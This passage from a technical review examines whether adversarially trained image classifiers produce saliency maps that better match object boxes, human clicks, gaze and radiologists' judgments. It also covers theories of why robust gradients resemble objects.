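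Like the mass score, the ratio is sensitive to extreme values, and Santos and colleagues present it only as box plots. Their study therefore confirms the direction of the effect but adds little on its size. Still, three teams found an advantage for robust gradients with different networks, pictures, human markings and scores, so the advantage is unlikely to be an artefact of any single score.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

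For the activation-based methods, Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference between robust and standard networks on either overlap score. The two kinds of network also produced similar-looking maps for most pictures.

Comparing so few networks could miss a real difference, but the spread of the scores limits how large that difference can be. If a group of networks is split into two equal halves, their average scores can differ by at most twice the standard deviation of the whole group, reaching that limit only if all the networks within each half have the same score. The last column below applies this limit to the box localization scores that Nourelahi and colleagues report for their standard and PGD-trained networks.

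| Method | Family | Average box localization | Largest possible average gap between robust and standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM (six networks) | Activation | 67.6% | 3.3 points |
| Grad-CAM | Activation | 62.3% | 28.3 points |
| Extremal perturbation | Perturbation | 59.1% | 5.1 points |
| RISE | Perturbation | 56.7% | 14.1 points |
| Plain gradient | Gradient | 47.0% | 13.8 points |
| LIME | Perturbation | 45.5% | 5.8 points |
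| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 45.0% | 8.5 points |
| SHAP | Gradient | 42.6% | 13.3 points |
| Meaningful perturbation | Perturbation | 31.6% | 6.2 points |

CAM's average could differ by at most 3.3 points between robust and standard networks, so its null result is informative for GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, the three architectures on which CAM can be used. The limit for Grad-CAM is too loose to be useful. But Nourelahi and colleagues describe the results of CAM and Grad-CAM as almost identical, so the 3.3-point limit probably applies to Grad-CAM too on those three architectures. Grad-CAM's wide spread would then come from AlexNet and MobileNet, where its average would have to be about 54%. On those two architectures, the test could miss a considerably larger difference between robust and standard networks.

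By the same reasoning, the plain gradients of the robust networks can average at most 53.9%, well below the averages for CAM and Grad-CAM in the table. Someone who only wants a map that matches the box would therefore gain more from switching to Grad-CAM than from adversarial training. Grad-CAM takes 34 milliseconds per picture, against 26 for the plain gradient, and doesn't reduce accuracy. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend the CAM family for both robust and standard networks. Wang and colleagues agree that these maps match boxes better, but left them out of their comparison because the gradients stop at a late layer. They argue that this makes the maps less faithful to the model's behaviour around the particular picture.

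Santos and colleagues, however, found that PGD-trained networks had a higher ratio of object to background attribution with Grad-CAM and with guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by guided backpropagation. The ratio did not rise significantly with the network's confidence for either method, although it had for the three gradient-based maps.

Both findings can be correct, because the scores respond to different changes. Suppose a Grad-CAM map has a value of 0.8 everywhere on the object and 0.4 everywhere else, a ratio of 2. Squaring every value gives 0.64 on the object and 0.16 elsewhere, a ratio of 4. The highest pixel stays in the same place, and any area that one threshold selected before squaring can be selected afterward with another threshold. The pointing game therefore gives the same result, and so does box localization when the evaluator picks the best threshold for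 each set of maps, as Nourelahi and colleagues do, following Choe and colleagues. If adversarial training increases the contrast of Grad-CAM maps without moving the highlighted areas, Santos and colleagues would record an improvement that Nourelahi and colleagues would not.

It is unknown whether this is what happened, because no one has applied both kinds of score to the same Grad-CAM maps in these studies. The studies also differ in other ways that might matter. A mask excludes the background in the corners of a box, so a small shift towards the object's outline could raise the ratio but leave the box score unchanged. Santos and colleagues also deliberately included pictures with low confidence, while Nourelahi and colleagues' main test used only pictures that both networks had labelled correctly. The larger study's null result is the better guide to whether robust classifiers' maps locate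 the object better.

Another experiment by Santos and colleagues suggests why Grad-CAM would respond less to adversarial training than pixel gradients do. They trained two PreActResNet-18 networks in the standard way, one with Adam and one with stochastic gradient descent, and two adversarially, one with PGD and one with FGSM, a one-step attack. They calculated integrated gradients for the input and for each of four successive blocks of layers, and measured how well the maps of different networks agreed. At the input, the two adversarially trained networks agreed much more closely than the two standard ones. Agreement between the standard networks rose steeply from block to block, and by the last block it was about as strong as between the adversarially trained networks.

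Adversarial training thus seems to affect maps near the pixels most and maps of the late layers, which Grad-CAM uses, much less. In a related comparison, networks with different architectures had more similar maps when trained with the same attack than when trained normally, for every method except Grad-CAM. This comparison measured agreement between networks, not overlap with the object, so it makes the null result for Grad-CAM more plausible but does not test it.

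### Perturbation-based maps

Nourelahi and colleagues tested four methods that hide parts of the picture: RISE, LIME, meaningful perturbation and extremal perturbation. Meaningful perturbation searches for the smallest blurred mask that lowers the class score as far as possible. Extremal perturbation fixes the size of the area in advance and combines the results for several sizes. On pictures that both versions of a network labelled correctly, neither version had significantly better maps.

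On 2,000 randomly chosen pictures, the standard networks did better, probably because robust networks make more mistakes. The robust ResNet-50 mislabels about 44% of ImageNet pictures and the standard one about 24%. RISE weights its masks by the model's output for the class, so if the model gives the correct class a very low probability no matter which parts of the picture are hidden, the weights contain little information about where the object is.

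The overall averages fit this explanation. RISE's average box localization fell by 14.1 points between the correctly labelled pictures and the random ones, from 56.7% to 42.6%, while the plain gradient's fell by only 6.6, from 47.0% to 40.4%. In the pointing game, the standard deviation of RISE's scores between networks rose from 1.9 to 7.7 points, as it would if some networks had lost much more than others. Testing only on correctly labelled pictures is a fair way to isolate the quality of the maps, but anyone who has to explain all of a robust model's outputs must also explain its mistakes, and perturbation maps may well be worse on those pictures.

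The null result on correctly labelled pictures also depends on careful tuning. Nourelahi and colleagues used 250 other pictures to search for the best settings for each combination of method and network, and the best settings for robust networks were often very different from the usual ones. RISE normally makes its masks from a 7 by 7 grid. The standard networks kept this grid, except MobileNet, which used 6 by 6, while the robust networks did best with 3 by 3 or 4 by 4. Meaningful perturbation worked best with 10 optimisation steps on robust networks and 400 or 500 on standard ones.

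With the default settings for both, robust networks would probably have worse perturbation maps. The tuning prevents that, but the maps being compared are then not quite the same kind, since masks with larger cells produce a coarser map. Robust networks may need more of the object to stay visible, or to be hidden in one piece, before their output changes much, but the study did not test this.

### Differences between networks

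There are large differences between architectures that the averages don't show. The table below gives the scores Nourelahi and colleagues report for each network on correctly labelled pictures, averaged over all the methods except CAM.

| Architecture | Pointing game, standard | Pointing game, robust | Box localization, standard | Box localization, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.96% | 77.47% | 43.81% | 41.78% |
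| GoogLeNet | 84.59% | 84.32% | 50.90% | 52.59% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 83.42% | 83.61% | 50.31% | 50.65% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.43% | 84.79% | 45.67% | 52.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.13% | 84.63% | 46.11% | 53.27% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50, which gained more than 4 points in the pointing game and more than 6 in box localization. GoogLeNet and MobileNet-v2 hardly changed, and AlexNet got slightly worse. With 2,000 pictures, a single method's score has a standard error of about 1 point, so differences of a few tenths of a point are within sampling error, but the gains for DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50 are well beyond it.

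Each row combines three gradient-based methods with five others, so AlexNet's gradient maps may have improved while its other maps got worse. Even so, ResNet-50 had the largest gain of the five networks. Wang and colleagues tested only that architecture, so their figures may overstate what other networks would gain.

With standard training, the two networks that gained most, DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50, scored well below GoogLeNet and MobileNet-v2 on both measures, although they are more accurate classifiers. Adversarial training brought them level or slightly ahead. It may therefore correct a defect in the gradients of certain architectures rather than improve every network's maps by a similar amount, but five architectures are too few to tell which.

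Nourelahi and colleagues also tested two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which mixes unaltered and attacked pictures. One was trained with a single attack step per attacked picture and the other with five.

| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pointing game | Box localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.15% | 80.13% | 46.11% |
| AdvProp, one step | 77.31% | 83.34% | 50.11% |
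| AdvProp, five steps | 77.01% | 78.54% | 48.07% |
| PGD only | 56.25% | 84.63% | 53.27% |

The network trained with one-step AdvProp achieved 71% of full adversarial training's gain in the pointing game and 56% of its gain in box localization, and it was slightly more accurate than the standard network. Overlap can therefore improve without losing 20 points of accuracy, and the improvement cannot be merely a side effect of comparing a less accurate classifier with a more accurate one.

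But overlap did not simply increase with the strength of the attack used in training. The five-step network scored lower than the one-step network on both measures, and below the standard network in the pointing game. Overlap also did not rise with robustness as the paper measures it. Under attack, the two AdvProp networks correctly labelled 69.02% and 73.55% of pictures, compared with 36.11% for the PGD-trained network, which had the best maps. The AdvProp figures are surprisingly high for networks trained partly on unaltered pictures, and they would need confirmation with stronger attacks before anyone concluded from them that greater robustness does not bring greater overlap.

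### l2 and l-infinity training

These results may not apply equally to all kinds of adversarial training. The figures from Wang and colleagues cover only l2 training with a bound of 3.0. They also used two ResNet-50 networks trained with l-infinity bounds of 4/255 and 8/255 to test their theory that robust gradients point more directly at nearby decision boundaries, but they did not report box scores for these networks. The l-infinity networks fitted the theory better than the standard network but less well than the l2 one, so the theory gives some reason to expect that l-infinity training improves overlap less than l2 training does.

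Nourelahi and colleagues give the l2 norm, with a bound of 3.0 and seven steps, in a note on the attacks they used to measure accuracy under attack. The note doesn't establish that they trained with the same bound, though that would be natural. The networks' accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because their robust ResNet-50 labels 56.25% of unaltered pictures correctly, between the 62.83% that Salman and colleagues obtained with l2 training at 3.0 and the 54.53% they obtained with l-infinity training at 8/255. The study is therefore most safely described as using PGD training, probably with the l2 norm.

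Santos and colleagues report an attack size of 0.13 but don't name the norm. On pixel values from 0 to 1, an l-infinity bound of 0.13 would be about 33/255, four times the larger of the usual ImageNet bounds. The settings make more sense if the software had already divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about 0.247 for CIFAR-10. On that scale, 8/255 becomes 0.127, and the paper's step sizes, 0.03 for PGD and 0.16 for FGSM, match 2/255 and 10/255. The training was therefore probably l-infinity with a bound of 8/255. If so, and if Nourelahi and colleagues used l2 training, the networks in the Santos study are the only l-infinity-trained ones in the three studies whose maps were scored for overlap.

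If these readings are right, robust gradients overlap objects more after both l2 and l-infinity training, but the evidence differs in quality. The l2 evidence consists of numerical scores on ImageNet pictures with boxes, while the l-infinity evidence consists of a ratio, shown only in box plots, for small pictures from ten classes. The ratio cannot establish whether l-infinity training would improve box localization, because a map can gain contrast without its selected area changing.

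Each study also scored overlap for only one PGD-trained version of each network, so none of them can show whether a weaker bound, which reduces accuracy less, would bring most of the benefit. Salman and colleagues released ResNet-50 networks trained with several l2 and l-infinity bounds. A researcher could score all of them on the same pictures, with the same maps and thresholds, without training anything new.

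## Comparisons with where people look and click

When people pick out what makes a dog recognisable, they mostly choose its face, which a box around the whole dog does not single out. Several groups have compared attribution maps with records of which parts people click on or look at. Few studies have directly tested robust models so far, so the doubt that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues expressed in 2020 remains. Most of the studies below either do not compare a robust model with a standard one of the same design or train their models on the human records.

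### The ClickMe data

The largest set of such records comes from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from both games to compare 84 networks with people. In each game, one player selects the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. These parts appear on a blank canvas, and a second player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The second player is another person in Clicktionary and a VGG-16 network in ClickMe. The importance of a pixel is the probability that a player clicked on it.

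Clicktionary covers 200 ImageNet pictures and ClickMe covers 196,499, but Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable. ClickMe players might also learn which parts VGG-16 responds to, and their clicks would then partly reflect what that network responds to. In both games, people mostly ignored the surroundings and chose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

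For each network, Fel and colleagues computed saliency maps and took the Spearman correlation with the human map of the same picture, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels. People don't agree perfectly with each other either. When Fel and colleagues split the players at random into two halves, 1,000 times over, the maps of the two halves had an average correlation of 0.66. They therefore divided each network's average correlation by this figure:

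$$\text{Alignment} = \frac{\text{mean correlation between network and human maps}}{0.66}$$

An alignment of 100% means that the network's maps match people's maps as well as the maps from one half of the players match those from the other half. The best network, a DenseNet-121, reached 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Networks more accurate than this one tended to have lower alignment. A ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy on ImageNet had an alignment of 22%, the same as BagNet-33, which is only 63% accurate. The decline also appeared with the Clicktionary maps. It remained when Fel and colleagues shrank the ClickMe maps by factors of 4 and 16, so pixel-level noise in the gradients does not explain it.

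As a baseline, Fel and colleagues compared the average of all ClickMe maps, which is brightest near the middle, with each picture's own ClickMe map. Only 42 of the 84 networks produced saliency maps that matched people's clicks better than this average, which is the same for every picture.

Clicks record which parts of an image people find important, but not how people use those parts. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures in which only some of the important pixels were visible, gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal, and tested the networks on the same task. Among networks that had not been trained on human maps, those with higher ClickMe alignment also tended to make more human-like decisions (a correlation of 0.51), but Clicktionary alignment was not significantly correlated with how human-like the decisions were (0.21). Agreement on which parts are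 important is therefore weak evidence that networks and people use them in the same way.

### Robust models and clicks

Thirteen of the 84 networks were trained for robustness to noise or adversarial attacks, and the paper cites Salman and colleagues' released models as one of its two sources for this group. Fel and colleagues plot the scores of these networks but do not list them or say which norm the adversarially trained ones used. None of the robust networks can have scored above 38%, the score of a standard DenseNet-121, which had the highest alignment of all 84.

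Three years later, largely the same research group reported a more favourable result in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). They compared ClickMe maps with maps from networks in a large public library. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 aligned best, capturing about 50% of the variance in the human maps. Alignment dropped steeply among more accurate networks, which the researchers attribute to those networks' use of other cues, such as background textures.

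This is the best evidence that a robust model's gradients highlight the parts that people choose. Low accuracy alone can't explain the result, because the robust network also beat standard networks of similar accuracy. But the evidence comes from one network, and the paper doesn't name the norm or give a score for the same architecture with standard training. It cites a 2018 paper for this network, and that paper combined adversarial training with extra layers that denoise internal features, so adversarial training may not be the only difference.

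The size of the result is also uncertain. Linsley and colleagues measured alignment as a correlation, and a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25% of the variance. They also used smoothed gradients, whereas the 2022 study used plain saliency maps. Either the smoothing or the choice of robust network could explain why a robust model came first in 2025 when none exceeded 38% in 2022.

An experiment with artificial images suggests that robust maps could match clicks better without filling more of a bounding box. In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) used images with two marked regions, one that only shows where the object is and one that distinguishes its class. They trained a ResNet-34 normally and with single-step l-infinity adversarial training. When they counted only the distinguishing region as correct, adversarial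 training raised precision from 16.2% to 30.8% and recall from 44.5% to 65.1%. The corresponding F1 scores are about 0.24 for the standard network and 0.42 for the robust one.

The result reversed when the score also required the map to identify the region that only shows location, with precision falling from 32.6% to 29.2% and recall from 9.9% to 6.4%. Gong and colleagues explain that the robust maps were sparser and gave less attribution to the rest of the object. Some of this change would lower a box score, even though it would improve agreement with clicks. The designers of the images knew which parts identified the class, so the experiment needed no human judgment, but the images are much simpler than photographs.

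### Training on human maps

Researchers can also train a network to match people's clicks directly. Fel and colleagues call their method the neural harmonizer. It adds a penalty for disagreement between the network's saliency map $g$ and the human map $\phi$ to the usual classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$:

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(\phi))^{+} \right\|_2 + L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

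Here $P_i$ shrinks a map to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes, $z$ rescales it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only the more important areas count. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

This training raised the ClickMe alignment of a vision transformer from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. Fel and colleagues also computed attention rollouts, which trace how a transformer passes information between patches of the picture. The rollouts' correlation with the human maps was about the same with harmonization (0.38) as without it (0.393). Pixel gradients can thus become much more human-like while another map of the same network matches people about as well as before, as Nourelahi and colleagues found for Grad-CAM after adversarial training.

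A harmonized ResNet-50, which was trained on people's clicks, reached an alignment of 45.0%. If the robust ResNet-50's figure of about 50% is on the same scale, adversarial training brought the network about as close to people's clicks as training on the clicks did. Harmonized networks of other designs reached up to 74.5%, so much higher alignment is possible.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) applies the same protocol to joint energy-based models, which are classifiers that also learn what typical pictures look like. Its importance maps come from a compressed code of the picture instead of the pixels, so they cannot replace a test of adversarially trained networks.

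### Where attacks fall

An adversarial attack also shows which pixels a network is sensitive to. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class. For each picture, they used three steps of l2 PGD and a search over $\epsilon$ to find the smallest perturbation that changed the network's prediction. They computed the Spearman correlation between this perturbation and the picture's ClickMe map, and called the average over all pictures the network's adversarial alignment. Each step of PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so this measure is similar to comparing gradient maps with clicks.

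More accurate networks took larger attacks to fool (a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and attack size), but the attacks fell less on the parts of the image that people use (a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and adversarial alignment). MixNet-L, with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38. The most accurate network, a very large transformer with 89.57% accuracy, had an alignment of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to change pixels that people consider unimportant. Convolutional networks had better alignment than transformers on average.

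The 283 networks included four ResNet-50s that Linsley and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks, with bounds of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the usual ImageNet bounds of 4/255 and 8/255 lie between the second and third of these. The robust networks withstood large attacks and had what the paper describes as moderate adversarial alignment. Attacks on them still changed the surroundings at least as much as the object, as did attacks on every other network not trained on human maps. This result is less favourable to robust models than the 2025 one, and it directly tests l-infinity training. But the paper gives the four alignment scores only in plots, and an attack differs from a saliency map because it has to alter the image enough to change the network's label.

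Attacks on the 14 harmonized networks matched the human maps significantly more closely than attacks on any other network, and often distorted a monkey's face while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Training on human maps also made networks harder to attack. The average attack needed to fool a harmonized ResNet-50 had an l2 length of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one that was 14% less accurate. Human-like gradients and robustness therefore seem to go together to some extent, even when the training aims only at the gradients. The most accurate standard networks were an exception, because they tolerated large attacks but those attacks were the least human-like.

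### Gaze

No study seems to have directly compared ordinary robust and standard models with gaze data. The closest is another experiment by Gong and colleagues, which used CUB-GHA, a set of bird photographs with records of where bird experts looked while identifying the species. With standard training, saliency maps highlighted the bird's whole body, while the experts concentrated on particular parts such as the head. The top 5% of pixels in the saliency maps overlapped by 33.4% with the top 5% in the gaze maps, compared with about 5% expected for random maps.

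With the strongest version of their adversarial training, the overlap rose to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. This training used the experts' gaze maps. It made the largest harmful changes to pixels the experts had ignored, and changed the pixels they had looked at most in the opposite direction, which makes the image easier to classify. The result shows that adversarial training can bring a model's attention closer to people's when it uses their gaze data, but not that ordinary l2 or l-infinity training does so by itself.

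Recent gaze studies address other questions. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trains a vision transformer on human fixations and compares it with a control trained on the same fixations matched to the wrong pictures. The model trained on correctly matched fixations agreed better with people than the control, so extra training on gaze data alone can't explain the difference. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) compares saliency maps from convolutional networks, transformers and a newer design called Mamba with eye-tracking records. It also measures how far the models agree with each other, since two models can agree closely and both differ from people.

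### Ratings and user studies

Doctors have compared robust and standard models more directly. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021), Han, Nebelung and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate saliency maps for 100 images from each of three collections: chest X-rays, knee MRI scans and lung CT scans. Scores ranged from 0, for highlighted spots with no relation to the disease, to 5, for spots that pointed to it clearly and unambiguously. One robust model had the usual design, and another had dual batch normalization, which uses separate layers to rescale the model's internal values for unaltered and attacked images.

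| Images | Standard | Robust | Robust, dual batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The differences among the three models were significant for every kind of image (p < 0.001). For X-rays and CT scans, adversarial training raised the radiologists' ratings of the maps from nearly useless to moderately useful. On MRI scans it helped very little without the separate layers, so the benefit may depend on the data and the details of training. The dual model got better ratings than the standard model while matching its diagnostic accuracy. Han and colleagues give an l-infinity bound as their example of a permitted change and used an $\epsilon$ of 0.005 for the X-ray model.

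These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and the task did not test whether the maps helped the radiologists reach a correct diagnosis.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses a similar design with 65 graduate students who had at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student rates gradient maps for 20 small pictures. The maps come from three models: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and one that combines adversarial training with smoothing of its internal feature maps. The students do not know which model produced a map. They rate whether each map gives enough information to understand the decision and whether it makes them trust the classification. Higher ratings would not show that the students understood the model better.

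*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps and finds that they more often left people's performance unchanged than improved it. In some cases the maps led people to trust the model's prediction when it was wrong. Robust models might make this problem worse if their maps are more convincing.

A stricter test of attribution maps is whether they help people predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants saw maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation and guessed the network's output for new images. The maps helped, but participants guessed correctly only 60.7% of the time. The study used a single architecture and did not compare robust with standard training. No published experiment of this kind seems to have made that comparison, so it is unknown whether the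 maps of robust models help people predict a model's output or notice its errors.

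## Theories of why robust gradients resemble objects

In several studies, gradients from robust models better match the boxes and clicks people use to mark objects, but the studies do not establish why. Most proposed explanations imply that a robust model's gradient should look more like the picture, or less like noise, but not that it should fall on the object. The clearest prediction that it will fall on the object holds only if the background carries no information about the label, which is doubtful for photographs.

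### Alignment with the image

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) starts from a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and picks the label by the sign of the sum. If $x$ is the picture and $z$ the list of weights, the score is $\langle x, z\rangle$ and its gradient is $z$ for every picture.

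The smallest change that flips the sign, measured by its l2 length, runs straight along $z$. A step of length $t$ in that direction changes the score by $t\|z\|$, and no other step of the same length changes it more. The score reaches zero when $t\|z\| = |\langle x, z\rangle|$, so the distance from the picture to the decision boundary is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

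where $\theta$ is the angle between the picture and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call the middle expression the alignment of the picture with its saliency map. For this classifier, alignment and robustness are the same number. The classifier can become more robust on a given picture only if its gradient points more nearly along the picture, and the gradient then looks more like the picture.

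A gradient can align better with the image without looking more like the object. Suppose a picture has four pixels, two on a dark object with a value of 0.2 and two on a bright background with a value of 0.9. Equal weights on the background pixels alone give an alignment of $(0.9+0.9)/\sqrt{2} = 1.27$, while equal weights on the object pixels alone give $(0.2+0.2)/\sqrt{2} = 0.28$. The classifier that uses the background is 4.5 times as robust on this picture, but its saliency map gives the object no weight. The highest possible alignment, 1.30, requires a gradient proportional to the picture. That gradient would put only 18% of its attribution on the object, which fills half the picture.

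Alignment also depends on how the software stores pixel values. Subtracting 0.55 from every pixel to centre the values on zero makes the object pixels −0.35 and the background pixels 0.35. Both sets of weights then have an alignment of 0.495, even though adding a suitable constant to each score would keep every prediction and every distance to the boundary the same. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and warn against equating alignment with interpretability, though they expect the two to rise together for most images.

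Such constants are also one reason why the link weakens in deep networks. Close to any picture, a typical network is a linear function plus a constant. With many classes, the boundary that matters is the one between the predicted class and its nearest rival. If $g$ is the gradient of the difference between their two scores and $\beta$ is the constant part of that difference, then

$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

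where $\tilde\rho$ is the distance to the boundary that the linear approximation gives. If the constant is large, a network can be robust on a picture without having an aligned gradient. An ordinary saliency map adds a further gap, because it uses the gradient of one class score, which may point in a different direction from $g$.

Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on networks made robust by penalising large gradients of the loss rather than by adversarial training. Among their ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, those with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On handwritten digits, alignment rose with robustness and then levelled off. Within a single digit network, pictures it classified more robustly also had more aligned gradients, but there was no visible relation between the two within a single ImageNet network.

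The ImageNet result is weaker than it appears because alignment ignores the sign of $\langle x, g\rangle$. In the ImageNet network that Etmann and colleagues examined, the signed value had a median of about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the picture about as often as towards it. Higher median alignment in such networks means that the signed values spread further from zero in both directions, not that the gradient consistently came to resemble the picture.

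In *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020) argue that a good map should highlight only the parts of a picture that distinguish one class from another, rather than the whole picture. The lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look much the same, so a map that explains the choice between them should highlight the upper half. They compare the gradient with the change that turns a picture into the nearest picture of the other class.

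This comparison also removes the problem of the constant. If a linear classifier with a constant $b$ labels $x_0$ and $x_1$ correctly as members of opposite classes, their distances to the boundary are $-(\langle x_0, z\rangle + b)/\|z\|$ and $(\langle x_1, z\rangle + b)/\|z\|$. The constant cancels from the sum:

$$\rho(x_0)+\rho(x_1) = \frac{\langle x_1 - x_0,\, z\rangle}{\|z\|} = \|x_1-x_0\|\cos\varphi$$

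where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the line from one picture to the other. For real images, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained a generator network to estimate the nearest picture of the other class. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the loss and either direction, in standard networks and in networks trained with l-infinity PGD:

| Images | With the picture, standard | With the picture, robust | With the change of class, standard | With the change of class, robust |
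|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and small squares | 0.022 | 0.151 | 0.026 | 0.222 |
| Handwritten 3s and 5s | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.345 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.081 |

Adversarial training raised both measures, and the robust gradients were closer to the change of class than to the picture. On X-rays, however, the cosine between the robust gradient and the change that should explain it was only 0.081, an angle of about 85 degrees, so the two were still almost perpendicular.

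Better alignment does not guarantee greater robustness either. On the digits, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also trained a network directly for alignment with the change of class. It reached a cosine of 0.678, about twice that of the PGD-trained network, but an l-infinity attack of size 0.357 made it misclassify half the test images, while the PGD-trained network reached that error rate at size 0.547.

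The predicted overlap between the gradient and the object depends on how the classes differ. If the nearest picture of the other class has a different object on the same background, the gradient should fall only on the parts of the object that change. If the two classes usually appear in different surroundings, the gradient may also fall on the background.

### Normals of nearby boundaries

Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation of a label should describe the boundary that separates it from other labels, most naturally by giving the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the normal. A deep network with ReLU units divides the space of possible pictures into many small regions and is linear within each, so its decision boundary is made of many flat pieces. The gradient at a picture depends only on the region containing it. If the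 nearest piece of boundary lies in another region, the gradient may be perpendicular to a plane that isn't part of the real boundary.

This matters less if the gradient changes slowly. Let $g(x)$ be the saliency map at $x$, and suppose that moving from $x$ to any point within a distance $\delta$ changes the map by at most $\lambda$ times the distance moved. Let $x'$ be the nearest point on the decision boundary, no further away than $\delta$, and $n$ the normal there. The proposition of Wang and colleagues is that

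$$\|n - g(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|$$

It follows directly from the assumption if the normal is the gradient at $x'$, which is how they compute it in their experiments. With more than two classes, this is an approximation, because the exact normal is the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

The bound alone does not imply that robust models have gradients closer to the normal. Adversarial training should lower $\lambda$, but it also moves the boundary further from the picture, which raises $\|x - x'\|$. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the distance directly in four ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. They also compared integrated gradients with their boundary-based version.

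| Training | Gradient to boundary gradient | Integrated gradients to boundary-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.48 | 17.07 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 1.61 | 1.45 |
| l2, 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

Adversarial training with the l2 bound reduced the first distance by a factor of about 20, and l-infinity training reduced it by a factor of about 4 or 5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because each kind of training restrains a different measure of the gradient. For a small perturbation, the worst l2 attack raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the gradient's l2 length, and the worst l-infinity attack raises it by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. They measured these distances in l2 length.

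Some of the reduction in distance may come only from shorter gradients. Adversarial training limits how quickly the loss can rise around a picture, which tends to shorten gradients. Halving every gradient would halve the distance without changing any gradient's direction or any map's appearance. The distance of 8.48 shows that the gradients were not scaled to length 1, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

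Wang and colleagues connected their theory to overlap with boxes. In the standard network, pictures whose gradient was closer to the boundary gradient tended to have higher overlap, with correlations of 0.46 for the mass score and 0.40 for IoU. But the boundary gradient can also be used as an attribution map, and in the standard network it scored the same as the plain gradient, 0.47 for mass and 0.33 for IoU. If robust gradients overlapped the object more because they were closer to the boundary gradient, the boundary gradient should have scored higher than the plain gradient in the standard network.

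Wang and colleagues reply that a single piece of boundary is not enough to capture the relevant features, and their boundary-based integrated gradients did score higher. However, both the boundary gradient and the plain gradient rose to 0.60 on the mass score in the robust network. Adversarial training therefore seems to have changed the boundaries themselves, not only how well the gradient tracks them. The proposition does not explain why the new boundaries should depend more on the object, since a boundary between "cow" and "horse" could depend partly on the pasture.

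### Changes that leave the set of natural images

A picture made of random pixel values almost always looks like static. Natural photographs occupy only a thin, curved surface, called the image manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. Training pictures all lie on this surface, so ordinary training does little to control how a network responds to changes that move a picture off it.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that standard networks have decision boundaries tilted towards directions in which real pictures hardly vary. For example, suppose pictures of one class have the values (1, 0.01) along two directions and pictures of the other have (−1, −0.01). The weights (1, 100) and (1, 0) both classify every picture correctly. With the weights (1, 100), a change of length 0.02 reaches the boundary, and nearly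 all of it is in the second direction, in which pictures hardly vary. With the weights (1, 0), reaching the boundary takes a change of length 1 towards the other class. Adversarial training with a bound of 0.5 would rule out the tilted weights, leaving a gradient that points along a direction in which pictures differ substantially.

Kim and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They attacked standard and adversarially trained networks with large l2 perturbations, passed each attacked picture through a generative model trained on the original pictures, and measured the distance between the attacked picture and its reconstruction. The distance was smaller for the adversarially trained networks and fell further as the training $\epsilon$ grew. They used both l2 and l-infinity bounds in training, but the largest l-infinity bound on CIFAR-10 was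 equivalent to only about 2.5/255.

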